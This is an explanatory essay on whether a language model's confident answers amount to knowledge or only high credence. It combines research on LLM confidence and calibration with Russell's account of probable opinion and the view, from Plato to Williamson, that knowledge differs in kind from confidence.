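# Whether a language model's confident answers are knowledge or only high credence

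## What the question asks

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often sound just as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. Philosophers have long distinguished knowledge from credence, a degree of belief in a proposition that can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person can reasonably be 95% confident of something false, but nobody can know something false. The dispute is over how to classify a language model's confident answers. The model may know the answer whenever it gets it right, or it may never have more than a high credence.

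### How a model comes to an answer

A language model produces true and false answers in the same way. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example "Who directed Fight Club?" The program picks a first token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, perhaps "David". It adds "David" to the end of the question and runs the model again on the longer text. This time it may pick "Fincher".

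The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal settings so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Later stages push it towards helpful and accurate replies. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining creates pressure towards falsehoods even when the text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday missing from the text by reading about other people's birthdays. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, the pretrained model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries,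 which occur many times. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and no chatbot replied that it did not know.

Still, a model does more than repeat sentences it has seen. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, by now an old model, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features for "Dallas is in Texas" become active first, and these connect to a separate representation of Austin as the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for Californian ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, that switch this refusal off.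 The unknown name "Michael Batkin" leaves it on. If the model recognises a name but has no facts to go with it, the refusal may still be switched off, and the model makes something up. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, but the findings suggest that two equally fluent answers can come from very different internal processes.

### Four readings of confidence

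Researchers who write that a model is "95% confident" may mean any of four things.

A model's confidence in an answer may mean the probability it gave to the answer's words. For "David Fincher", this is the probability of "David" times the probability of "Fincher" given "David". But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may give the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole sentence, and each wording gets only part of the total probability. A common way around this is to give the model a statement ("Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?") and measure the probability of the single token "True".

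Or they may have asked the same question many times. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines confidence in an answer as the fraction of repeated samples, for example twenty, that match it. In an illustration from Keeling and Street, 95 Finchers in 100 runs amount to a confidence of about 95%, while 40 Finchers, 25 Tarantinos and 35 Coppolas amount to about 40%. Nakkiran and colleagues first group the samples by meaning, so that all the Paris answers count together, and take the share of the largest group. The figure also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the question. Chief among them is the temperature, T, which enters where the model turns its raw score x for each token into a probability:

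p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

When the temperature T is close to 0, the top-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, and the model gives the same answer every time, even if another token scored almost as high. Keeling and Street suggest T = 1, the typical value in training, as the least arbitrary choice.

A third approach uses a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it processes a question. The probe might predict whether the coming answer will be correct, or whether ten sampled answers would agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes of the second kind on five small Qwen models. In nine of eleven tests on factual questions, at the layer where the probe first became informative, a classifier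 that saw only the words of the question did at least as well, which calls for some caution about what a probe detects.

Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is. The reply is a number or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". The model samples this reply token by token, like its other answers, so it may give different numbers on different occasions.

Outsiders can measure only what their access to a model allows. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use consistency across replies and four use the model's own statements. Sixteen need the model's internal states, which companies with closed models usually don't share.

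The choice matters because the readings disagreed in the Qwen models. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and the other signals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sample agreement and the probes matched each other moderately well. Of 15,000 replies on a confidence scale from 0 to 100, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The researchers then let the models answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering gives a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. Larger and newer models may well be more consistent, but "95% confident" on its own is ambiguous for any model. *Intrinsic confidence* is how strongly a model favours an answer over the alternatives, as measured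 from probabilities, repeated samples or activations. *Stated confidence* is the confidence the model expresses in its reply.

### Credence, belief and knowledge

Philosophers developed their vocabulary for people, and it does not fit these measurements neatly. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson gives the usual picture of credence, in which 1 is maximal confidence that a proposition is true and 0 is maximal confidence that it is false. For example, one might have a credence of about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny and about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2. A credence is a mental state, so treating a share of matching samples as a credence assumes that this statistic reveals a mental state.

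Outright belief has no number. On the traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a person either believes a proposition, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. Believing outright also takes more than thinking something likely. A football fan who considers the home team the clear favourite may recognise that it could lose, and so not yet believe outright that it will win. The encyclopedia's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) compares outright belief to being sure, or to having settled the question.

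Knowledge is factive, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't. People do sometimes say that spectators "knew" the home team would lose, even though it won in the last seconds. The philosopher Allan Hazlett takes such talk as evidence that "know" is not factive, but most epistemologists treat it as exaggeration.

On the usual view, a true belief is not enough for knowledge. Someone who is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails, and is right, has made a lucky guess. A traditional analysis therefore defines knowledge as justified true belief. Around 770, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara gave the counterexample of a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds real water under a rock. The traveller had a true belief and apparently good grounds for it, but was right only by luck.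 Epistemologists have proposed many repairs to the definition, but none is widely accepted.

Calibration is a property of confidence, and one can define it without mentioning knowledge at all. A model is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct, and 95% of those it gives with confidence 0.95. Calibration applies only to a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. A calibrated model can still have poor discrimination, meaning its confidence does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on models of up to 70 billion parameters, using sampled answers grouped by meaning. Models with only pretraining were close to calibrated when they answered directly. Models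 later trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, nor were models that reasoned step by step before answering.

### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, and its intrinsic and stated confidence are both 95% for every answer. Ninety-five answers are true and five are false. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the false answers from the true ones.

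If we first treat the answers as credences of 0.95 each, we should expect five errors in a hundred, and there are five. No single error shows that 0.95 was the wrong credence. A hundred correct answers would have been surprising, because the chance of that, if the answers are independent, is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

Suppose someone claims that the model knows each of its hundred answers. The claim is wrong about the five false answers, but it is harder to judge for the 95 true ones. The model was exactly as confident in the false answers, so one may doubt that its confidence in the true ones amounted to knowledge. However, it may have reached equally confident answers in different ways, working some out, as Claude worked out Austin, and producing others because a name looked familiar.

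Real models are seldom this tidy. In a test of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the one with buried evidence. OpenAI's model was much better calibrated in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), where its average stated confidence came within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average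 estimate was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, though letting a model choose the problems it rates most solvable tends to select its overestimates.

The tidy case is useful because it removes miscalibration from the argument. Nobody can blame the five errors on an inflated number.

### Three questions that often run together

Whether a sentence is true depends on what the world is like. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is true that it landed heads, though no one can tell. Accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is the share of answers that are true in this sense, and in the example it is 95%.

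Whether the model knows also depends on the model. It would need a state that counts as belief, or something close enough, and that state would have to be linked to the fact in the right way. People often use "know" and "knowledge" more loosely. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes expanding a model's "knowledge boundary", meaning that the model encodes more facts. (The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a confident error, which would cover all five false answers; other researchers define the word differently.) Some philosophers accept a lightweight sense of "know" that requires little more than encoding a fact. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want the number who answer "Vienna". By that count the model knows 95 things. The dispute is about the stronger sense, which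 rules out lucky guesses.

Whether a user gains knowledge from a model is a further question. A traveller can learn from a printed timetable when the train leaves, even though the timetable has no beliefs. So a user might gain knowledge from a model that has none. A user with good reason to distrust a model might also fail to gain knowledge that the model has. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs and judges their output by how it functions for the people who read it. By that standard, a model that writes "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, even if the sentence turns out to be true.

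Most of the philosophical disagreement concerns the model itself. Bertrand Russell held in 1912 that a firm belief is knowledge only if it is true and has the right grounds. He thought much of what people take for knowledge is "probable opinion", his term for belief that is neither knowledge nor error, or that someone holds hesitantly. Other philosophers hold that knowledge differs in kind from confidence, so that no credence, however high, amounts to it. Those who think degrees of confidence are enough reply that a well-calibrated credence serves every purpose for which anyone needs "knowledge". Sceptics about machine minds deny that a model has beliefs or credences at all. Reliabilists would credit a model with knowledge if its way of forming answers produces true ones often enough. Defenders of a safety condition require instead that the answer, formed as it was, could not easily have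 been false.

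## Russell on knowledge, error and probable opinion

Bertrand Russell set out his account of knowledge in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In its thirteenth chapter, "Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion", he asks whether we can ever know anything, or "merely sometimes by good luck believe what is true". One could ask the same about a language model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly.

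In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) surveys early textbooks and finds that many of Russell's contemporaries considered knowing a distinct mental act rather than a kind of believing. Russell held that knowledge is a kind of belief, so he had to explain which beliefs count as knowledge.

### True beliefs that are not knowledge

Russell rejects the simplest proposal, that every true belief counts as knowledge, with two examples. In the first, a man correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. The late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman, but the man believes this only because he thinks it was Balfour, so he doesn't know it. In the second, a newspaper guesses the result of a battle and prints it before any telegram has arrived. The guess is correct and some inexperienced readers believe it, but they don't know who won.

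Russell concludes that a true belief is not knowledge if the believer deduced it from a false one. In the newspaper case, the false belief is presumably that the paper had news of the battle. A true belief is also not knowledge if the believer reached it by invalid reasoning. For example, "Socrates was a Greek" does not follow from "all Greeks are men" and "Socrates was a man", so nobody can come to know it by inferring it from them.

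Valid reasoning from true premises is still not enough for knowledge. The man who was thinking of Balfour could validly deduce many things from his true belief about the letter B without knowing any of them, because he does not know the premise. But a definition of knowledge that requires known premises is circular. Russell avoids the circularity by distinguishing *derivative* knowledge, which a person validly deduces from *intuitive* knowledge, from intuitive knowledge itself, which does not rest on further premises.

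### Inference by association

This definition leaves out most of what people know, because they seldom deduce it. Russell's example is someone who reads in the newspaper that the King has died. Unlike a child working through the letters one by one, a practised reader goes straight to the meaning without making a logical inference. Yet it would be absurd to deny that the reader knows what the newspaper announces.

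So Russell also accepts what he calls "psychological inference", in which one belief leads to another by some route other than logic, such as association. But there must also be a valid logical inference from the first belief to the second, and the person must be able to discover it by reflection. He admits that "discoverable" is vague, since it doesn't specify how much reflection the person may need.

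In Russell's account, the newspaper reader *knows* that the newspaper announces the King's death, but is only "fairly well justified" in believing that the King is dead. The justification is that newspapers would not print such an announcement if it were false. A model's factual answers resemble the belief that the King is dead. Russell's reason for trusting that belief is close to later theories based on how reliable a belief's source is, or how easily the belief could have been false.

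### Two kinds of self-evidence

Intuitive knowledge has no premises to check, so Russell needs another way to tell it from error. He finds two kinds of self-evidence. The stronger kind comes from acquaintance, his term for direct awareness of something without inference. Someone who knows the hour of sunset can judge that the sun is setting without looking, but someone who looks west on a clear evening is acquainted with the fact itself. Acquaintance with a fact is possible only if the fact exists, so it guarantees that the corresponding judgement is true. Much of this acquaintance is private. If Desdemona loved Cassio, only she could be acquainted with her love, and Othello could only form a judgement about it. But many minds can be acquainted with the same universals, which are general properties and relations such as whiteness.

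Even acquaintance does not make anyone infallible. To get from seeing the sun to judging that "the sun is shining", a person has to separate the sun from the shining. They may make a mistake in doing so, and then believe that their judgement matches the fact when it doesn't.

The weaker kind of self-evidence belongs to judgements themselves. It has degrees, from the highest down to "a bare inclination in favour of the belief". Russell imagines listening to a horse trot away along a hard road. At first we are certain we hear the hoofs. Later we wonder whether it is imagination, the blind upstairs, or our own heartbeats, and in the end we know we hear nothing. Higher degrees deserve more trust, but they are only a partial guarantee of truth. Long arguments are therefore risky, since each step, as in a geometrical proof, needs some self-evidence of its own, and in difficult reasoning a step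 may have very little.

This weaker self-evidence is the nearest thing in the chapter to a credence.

### Russell's three categories

Russell sorts beliefs into three categories. A firm belief is knowledge if it is true and is either intuitive or derived, by logic or by association, from intuitive knowledge that logically entails it. A firm belief that is false is error. All other beliefs, including any held hesitantly, are probable opinion.

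| | True and properly based | True but not properly based | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm belief | Knowledge | Probable opinion | Error |
| Hesitant belief | Probable opinion | Probable opinion | Probable opinion |

A firm belief can be knowledge, error or probable opinion, but a hesitant belief is always probable opinion. Oddly, this means that someone who hesitantly believes a falsehood has not committed an error in Russell's sense. The man with the letter B is another awkward case. If he was sure of the letter, his belief is neither knowledge nor error, so it must be probable opinion, even though his grounds for it were wrong. "Probable opinion" covers every belief that is neither knowledge nor error, and the name fits some of them badly.

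The table also makes the boundaries look sharper than Russell thought. A belief is either true or false, but its grounds can be better or worse, and he writes that knowledge "merges into" probable opinion. He warns that any very precise definition would mislead, and he thinks most of what people ordinarily call knowledge is probable opinion to some extent. When several probable opinions fit together, each becomes more probable than it would be alone. Many scientific hypotheses gain their support this way, but coherence by itself never produces certainty.

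### What changed after 1912

*Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) traces Russell's most famous counterexample, the stopped clock, to his *Human Knowledge: Its Scope and Limits* (1948). Someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time, and so correctly believes that it is 9:12. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell called this the "stock example" of a true belief that is not knowledge. His rule from 1912 already covers it, because the person relies on the false belief that the clock is running.

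Edmund Gettier's better-known cases of 1963, in which a justified true belief falls short of knowledge, resemble the stopped clock. Landini's *A Neo-Russellian Defence of Knowledge as Justified True Belief* uses Russell's point about premises to answer them. Landini proposes that good reasoning justifies a conclusion only together with its premises. The person looking at the clock is then justified only in believing "the clock is going and it is 9:12". That belief is false, so the case no longer counts against the traditional definition.

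Russell still held that knowledge must be true, but he became less confident about its foundations. In 1921 he gave up the idea that we are directly acquainted with sense-data, such as colours, sounds and smells. In *Sense-Data in Russell's Theories of Knowledge*, Savage describes this, to a first approximation, as a change from absolutely certain to relatively certain data, but adds that there is evidence that Russell had regarded perfectly certain data as an ideal all along. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell also saw no reason to think that we can tell knowledge from error by examining beliefs without looking at outside facts. If he was right, nobody could identify a model's knowledge just by looking at its activations. A probe might find a feature that usually accompanies true answers, but somebody would first have to check the answers against the world.

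In *Theory of Knowledge* (1926), his article for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Russell extends the word "knowledge" to propositions that are "only rather probable", which he would have classed as probable opinion in 1912. He now ranks beliefs by grades of certainty. Beliefs about logic, mathematics and the facts of perception have the highest grade, those based on memory have a lower one, and those about unobserved matter have a lower one still.

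*Human Knowledge* goes further and treats knowledge itself as a matter of degree. Verhaegh quotes its description of knowledge as "a term incapable of precision" and notes that Russell held this view throughout his career. According to *Russell and Logical Empiricism* (2020), *Human Knowledge* rests scientific realism on five postulates that experience cannot justify. Russell says in the introduction that we know these postulates in one sense but not in another, and that in the second sense "we know nothing whatever". He calls knowledge in that more demanding sense a "delusive vision".

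The book also distinguishes two meanings of probability. One is frequency, such as how often a coin lands heads. The other is "degree of credibility", which concerns how doubtful something is. Russell later illustrated the difference with a history of the Saxon invasion of England, which had convinced him that the chieftain Hengist was real but that his brother Horsa was perhaps a legend. One might be able to count how often evidence like that for Horsa had proved misleading. Usually no such count is available, but we still find some things more doubtful than others. Russell thought this kind of doubt mattered more in science than mathematical probability, because the premises of scientific inferences are themselves uncertain.

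### Sorting the hundred answers

Applying Russell's scheme to language models is an extrapolation from what he wrote. We can return to the model with the hundred answers and assume, for the sake of argument, that it believes them.

Whether the model's answers are knowledge depends largely on whether 95% confidence counts as firm belief or hesitation, and Russell gives no number for the boundary. If it is hesitation, all hundred answers are probable opinion, so none of them is knowledge and even the five false ones are not errors. That would settle the dispute in favour of "only high credence", but many of the things people claim to know in everyday life would then be probable opinion too.

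If 95% confidence counts as firm belief, the five false answers are errors and the 95 true ones are a mixture of knowledge and probable opinion, depending on how the model arrived at each.

Like the man with the letter B, a language model can reach a true answer from a false premise. Suppose one of the questions asks for the time zone of the capital of Texas. A model that takes the capital to be Houston will answer "Central Time" and be right, since Houston and Austin are in the same zone. Its answer would be no more knowledge than the man's belief about the letter B was. Anthropic's experiments on the capital of the state containing Dallas suggest that researchers could sometimes detect such a false step inside the network.

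A model can also resemble the stopped clock. If its training data ends in the spring and someone asks it in the autumn who holds a certain office, it will name whoever held the office in the spring. It is right if nobody has replaced that person. Most offices change hands slowly, so the model will be right more often than the clock. But if it treats its information as current, it makes the same mistake as the person who thinks the clock is going.

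Russell distinguishes frequency from credibility, and the model's 95% success rate is a frequency across all its answers. Individual answers can still differ in credibility, as Hengist and Horsa did, with capitals better supported than rarely mentioned birthdays. Here researchers may be able to recover the statistics by counting errors separately for common and rare facts.

### Can the model discover the inference?

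Russell thought in 1926 that machines could not make inferences even by association. He wrote that if you lit a match in front of a chocolate machine every time you put in a penny, after a year the machine still would not release chocolate when you only lit a match. A dog learns to run to the dining room when it hears the gong. Language models are more like the dog in this respect, because during training, words that occur together in text come to make each other more probable.

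Association produces knowledge only if a supporting inference can be discovered. Answers in logic and arithmetic have the best chance of meeting this condition. A model that immediately answers that Socrates is mortal can usually write out the argument on request. The written argument may not describe what happened inside the network, but Russell does not require it to, since his newspaper reader had not performed any inference either. He does require the argument to begin from the knowledge that led to the belief, so a proof that the model makes up afterwards from unrelated premises would not qualify.

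"David Fincher directed Fight Club" is a harder case. The model gives this answer because the claim appears in many texts, but it does not logically follow that the claim is true, and no amount of reflection will make the inference valid. On a strict reading, then, a fact that the model has only from its training text does not count as knowledge.

But the strict reading would also exclude most of what people learn from others. Russell observed in 1959 that a great deal of accepted knowledge depends on testimony. In *Philosophy* (1927), he had discussed the problem through the example of asking a policeman the way. Normally we just believe the directions. If someone challenges us, we have to infer from the sounds we hear that the policeman intends to inform us, and "the more the inference is examined the more shaky it looks". A waxwork policeman with a gramophone inside could direct visitors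 just as convincingly. Russell did not conclude that we should ignore a policeman's directions. His later view, which allows for merely probable knowledge, suggests a more lenient proviso that the believer must be able to discover a good inference, but not necessarily a conclusive one.

Models have some trouble meeting even the lenient version. The newspaper reader can look at the page again, but a model working from memory cannot reread its training text and usually cannot identify the documents behind an answer. This is not a decisive objection, since few adults can remember where they learned, for example, that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A model that looks up a web page before answering is in a better position, because it can trace the step from the text to its answer. But if a model guesses a birthday that was never in its training data, there is no good inference to discover,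 even if the guess is correct.

Agreement can be some evidence for an answer that lacks a source. Russell argued in 1926 that accidental associations tend to differ from person to person, so conclusions on which people agree have a good chance of being valid. The three chatbots that gave three different wrong meanings for "PGGB" fit this pattern. But models trained on much the same text may pick up the same accidental associations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with separate experiences. Twenty matching samples from a single model are weaker still, because they show that the model has a stable tendency to give the answer, which can come from a mistake in the training text.

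### Does the model have a starting point?

Derivative knowledge must start from intuitive knowledge, which for the newspaper reader is knowledge of how the print on the page looks. It is doubtful whether a language model is directly aware of anything. If it isn't, it has no acquaintance in Russell's sense and cannot have the stronger kind of self-evidence.

The prompt is probably the model's closest equivalent to the newspaper in Russell's example. "The question mentions Fight Club" is to the model roughly what "the newspaper announces the King's death" is to the reader. The statement about the question is a plausible candidate for knowledge, but it concerns only what the text contains. To answer questions about the film itself, the model has to rely on what it absorbed in training.

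The weaker kind of self-evidence does not require acquaintance. A model can be overwhelmingly inclined to accept that 2 + 2 = 4. If self-evidence is only the strength of this inclination, intrinsic confidence measures it. On that reading, all hundred answers are equally self-evident, so self-evidence cannot pick out the ones the model knows. Russell could accept this, since he never treated this kind of self-evidence as a full guarantee of truth.

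Russell's later work is more accommodating in some ways. In his 1926 article, a *datum* is anything that one reacts to, because of past experience, as one originally reacted to something else. The dog's gong is a datum, and the words of a prompt could be too. He also held that the habit of saying "two and two are four" is a belief even if it is merely verbal.

Russell wrote in 1959, though, that belief and knowledge "have pre-verbal forms" and that nobody can analyse them correctly without recognising this. In the introduction to *Human Knowledge*, he traces even the assumptions of science back to animal habits of expectation, such as expecting things with a certain smell to be good to eat. A model trained only on text has never had such expectations about smells or food, but it has learned from the writing of people who had them. Models that also process images have a little more to start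 from. They can take in the black and white patterns on photographic plates that, as Russell remarked in 1926, are astronomers' main data.

If text is an acceptable starting point, the later Russell could count the answer "David Fincher" as knowledge, though of a lower grade than direct perception. Otherwise, the model's true answers are at best probable opinion, however many documents support them.

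## The view that knowledge differs in kind from confidence

Russell thought knowledge was belief that met further conditions, and in his later work he treated it as a matter of degree. A much older tradition treats knowledge as a distinct kind of state that no amount of confidence can produce by itself. If this older view is right, raising a model's confidence from 95% to 99.9% brings it no closer to knowledge.

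### Plato and Locke

In Book V of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks Glaucon whether knowledge and opinion are the same power. Powers such as sight and hearing have no colour or shape, so Socrates tells powers apart by what they deal with and what they bring about. Glaucon replies that knowledge and opinion must be different powers, because no reasonable person would identify "that which is infallible with that which errs".

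This argument does not show that knowledge differs in kind from opinion, because knowledge might be the part of opinion that gets things right in some special way. Winning lottery tickets never lose, though lottery tickets in general sometimes do, and they are still lottery tickets. Socrates also claims that different powers deal with different things, which would complete the argument. On his view, knowledge deals with what fully *is*, such as beauty itself, and opinion deals with the many beautiful things that also look ugly in some light. Nobody could then have a mere opinion about something that another person knows.

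Harte (2017), in *Knowing and Believing in Republic 5*, finds this result puzzling because surely one person can know what another only believes. Also, if knowledge of justice itself could not help philosophers know that a particular action is just, it would be little use to them in ruling a city, which is what Socrates wants them to do. Harte suggests that a power can have a special object without being limited to it. Sight is specially for colours, but we also see people and places. On this reading, one can both know and believe the same thing. On the stricter reading, "David Fincher directed Fight Club" is presumably a matter of opinion for people as well as language models, because it concerns the changing world.

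In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke described two faculties of the mind that deal with truth and falsehood, knowledge and judgement. Through knowledge, the mind perceives with certainty that two ideas agree or disagree, and through judgement it presumes this without perceiving it. A presumption that matches reality is a right judgement, but it isn't knowledge. Locke therefore called error a mistake of judgement, "not a fault of our knowledge". He would probably have classed all 100 of the model's factual answers as judgements, 95 right and five wrong.

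### Cook Wilson and Prichard

The Oxford logician John Cook Wilson (1849–1915) and his pupil H. A. Prichard, both contemporaries of Russell, were two of the most determined defenders of the view that knowing is a distinct mental act. According to Longworth's *Oxford Realism* (2024), they held that nobody can define knowledge, because any attempt to put it in other terms describes something else. Prichard thought that knowing and believing differ as red differs from blue.

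Cook Wilson argued that evidence that A is B, however strong, is compatible with A's not being B. On his view, a person who knows that A is B has a guarantee, which no amount of inconclusive evidence can provide. Prichard added that neither improving a belief nor feeling more convinced of it "will convert it into knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Cook Wilson* (2009) illustrates this with an example from J. L. Austin, a later Oxford philosopher. If no pig is in sight, buckets of pig food, marks on the ground and a smell are evidence that a pig lives there. Once the pig comes into view, anyone can see that it is a pig, which settles the question rather than adding to the evidence.

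By this standard, articles about Fight Club are only evidence about the film, like the buckets and the marks on the ground in the pig example. A model trained on ten thousand such articles has not seen the film, and neither has a person who has only read about it.

Cook Wilson wrote that "the man who knows does not believe at all what he knows". This sounds odd today because philosophers now use "believe" for almost any way of holding something true. He and Prichard used it more narrowly, for holding something true on grounds that one recognises as inconclusive. Longworth sees no reason to think they would have denied that people who know something also hold it true. They would only have denied that holding something true is basic. On their view, a person holds something true *because* they know it, believe it in the narrow sense, or have an opinion about it.

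They also thought that people who know can tell that they know. Cook Wilson argued that if a man's correct state of mind and his erroneous one are "quite indistinguishable to the man himself", he lacks knowledge even when he is correct, just as he does when he is in error. By this argument, if the model with the hundred answers cannot distinguish its five errors from its 95 true answers, it knows none of them and has only high credence.

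The principle behind the argument is doubtful, though. A very drunk person may be unable to tell that he is drunk, as Longworth points out, but a sober person can still tell that he is sober. Cook Wilson's own career is also awkward for his view. He held that Euclid's axiom of parallels was absolutely self-evident, and he tried in vain to find a contradiction in the geometries that reject it, which mathematicians have proved consistent. He explained ordinary mistakes by a separate state of "being under the impression", as when someone slaps a stranger on the back, assuming without question that he is a friend. Reflection is supposed to dispel such an impression, but Cook Wilson's conviction about geometry survived years of reflection.

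### Knowledge first

Timothy Williamson, whose *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) made this tradition prominent again, dropped its claim that knowers can always tell that they know, because our states change too gradually. In his example, a woman feels freezing at dawn and hot at noon, and warms up so slowly that she can't notice any difference from one moment to the next. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold at the next, because otherwise her judgement was too close to error to be knowledge. If she could know that she felt cold whenever she did, she would know it at dawn, so she would still feel cold a moment later and know that too, and so on until noon, when she is in fact hot. So at some moment she must feel cold without being in a position to know it. By the same reasoning, someone can know something without being in a position to know that they know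 it.

Williamson kept the rest of the view, that knowledge is a mental state and "cannot be analysed into more basic concepts". This is compatible with everyone who knows something also believing it. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can define red as "coloured" plus some further property that doesn't already involve red. Knowledge-first philosophers therefore reverse the usual order of explanation and use knowledge to explain belief, evidence and justification. For example, they take believing something to be, roughly, treating it as if one knew it.

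Williamson also identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows. Any proposition has probability 1 given itself, so whatever someone knows has probability 1 on their evidence. Climenhaga, in *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, notes that on this theory the knower still need not be certain. A timid knower's credence may be lower than the probability on their evidence. A model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.95 in "David Fincher" might therefore still know the answer.

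On this theory, a network's internals alone may not show whether it knows something. Imagine a world where someone else directed Fight Club and every source wrongly credits Fincher. A model trained there on the same text, in the same way, could end up with the same internal settings and give the same answer with the same activations. Our model might know who directed the film, but the other model could not, because its answer is false. If knowing is itself a mental state, the two models would be in different mental states with no difference inside them. Williamson accepts the corresponding result for people. Many other philosophers find it more natural to say that the mental state is the same and only its surroundings differ.

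### What "knowledge excludes error" means

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that knowledge excludes error. What they agree on is this:

□(Kp → p)

Here Kp means that someone knows p, and the box □ means "necessarily". Necessarily, if someone knows p, then p is true. This is just the factivity of knowledge. The box covers the whole sentence, and it is easy to slip from this into one of two stronger claims:

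Kp → □p (if someone knows p, then p could not have been false)

Kp → Cp (if someone knows p, then that person is certain of p)

A person can know something that could have been false, and can know it without being certain of it. *'The' Modal Fallacy* (Swartz, 1993) gives the example of Swartz's brother Paul, who has a daughter and two sons. That guarantees that Paul has at least one son, but he could have had no children. In the same way, people know that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which guarantees that he did, but the studio could have hired someone else. *Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) allows that a timid student may know the answer and have so little confidence in it that he doesn't believe it.

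The first slip, as Swartz shows, leads to the conclusion that we can know only the truths of logic and mathematics, and that everything else is opinion. A closely related one does away with knowledge altogether. If you really know something, you cannot be mistaken. But you might be drugged, or short-sighted, or someone might have lied to you, so you never really know anything. The version for language models goes like this:

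1. Whoever knows something cannot be wrong about it.
2. A language model can be wrong.
3. So a language model knows nothing.

The first premise is true if it means that nobody can both know something and be wrong about it. On that reading, the argument shows that the model doesn't know an answer only if the model is wrong about that answer, which is true of five of the hundred. For the argument to cover all hundred, the first premise would have to mean that anyone who knows something is incapable of error. That doesn't follow from the fact that only truths can be known. A cashier who miscounts once in a thousand times can still know how much is in the till tonight.

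Knowing p requires that p be true, but nobody has to be certain that it is. *Knowledge and Belief* reports the complaint that requiring truth is too strict because we can never be completely certain of it. That complaint rests on a similar confusion. Factivity by itself shows that the model does not know the five false answers, but it leaves open the main question of whether the model knows the 95 true ones.

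### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

Someone who avoids these mistakes can still think that knowledge requires certainty, but they need a separate argument for it. Infallibilists hold that people know something only if their evidence rules out every way of being wrong. Fallibilists disagree, and think people can know something even when their evidence leaves some possibility of error.

Lewis thinks the fallibilist statement "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error" seems contradictory, even to philosophers who are used to saying it. But infallibilism seems to imply that we know next to nothing, because there are possibilities of error everywhere, such as hallucinogens in the tap water. Lewis considers that conclusion absurd, and if he had to choose, he would take fallibilism as "the less intrusive madness".

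Climenhaga prefers the drawbacks of infallibilism to those of fallibilism. If a probability of 0.9 were enough for knowledge, it would be hard to see why the step from 0.89 to 0.9 should matter so much more than the equal step before it. (The epistemologist Laurence BonJour speaks of a supposed "magic" level.) Knowledge is also supposed to be something one can act on. But if someone with a credence of 0.9 in p is offered a bet that wins her $1 if p is true and loses her $10 if it is false, the expected value is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $10, or minus 10 cents. She should decline the bet, although by hypothesis she knows that she would win it. With a higher threshold, the same problem arises when the possible loss is larger. Some fallibilists answer that what people know depends partly on what is at stake for them.

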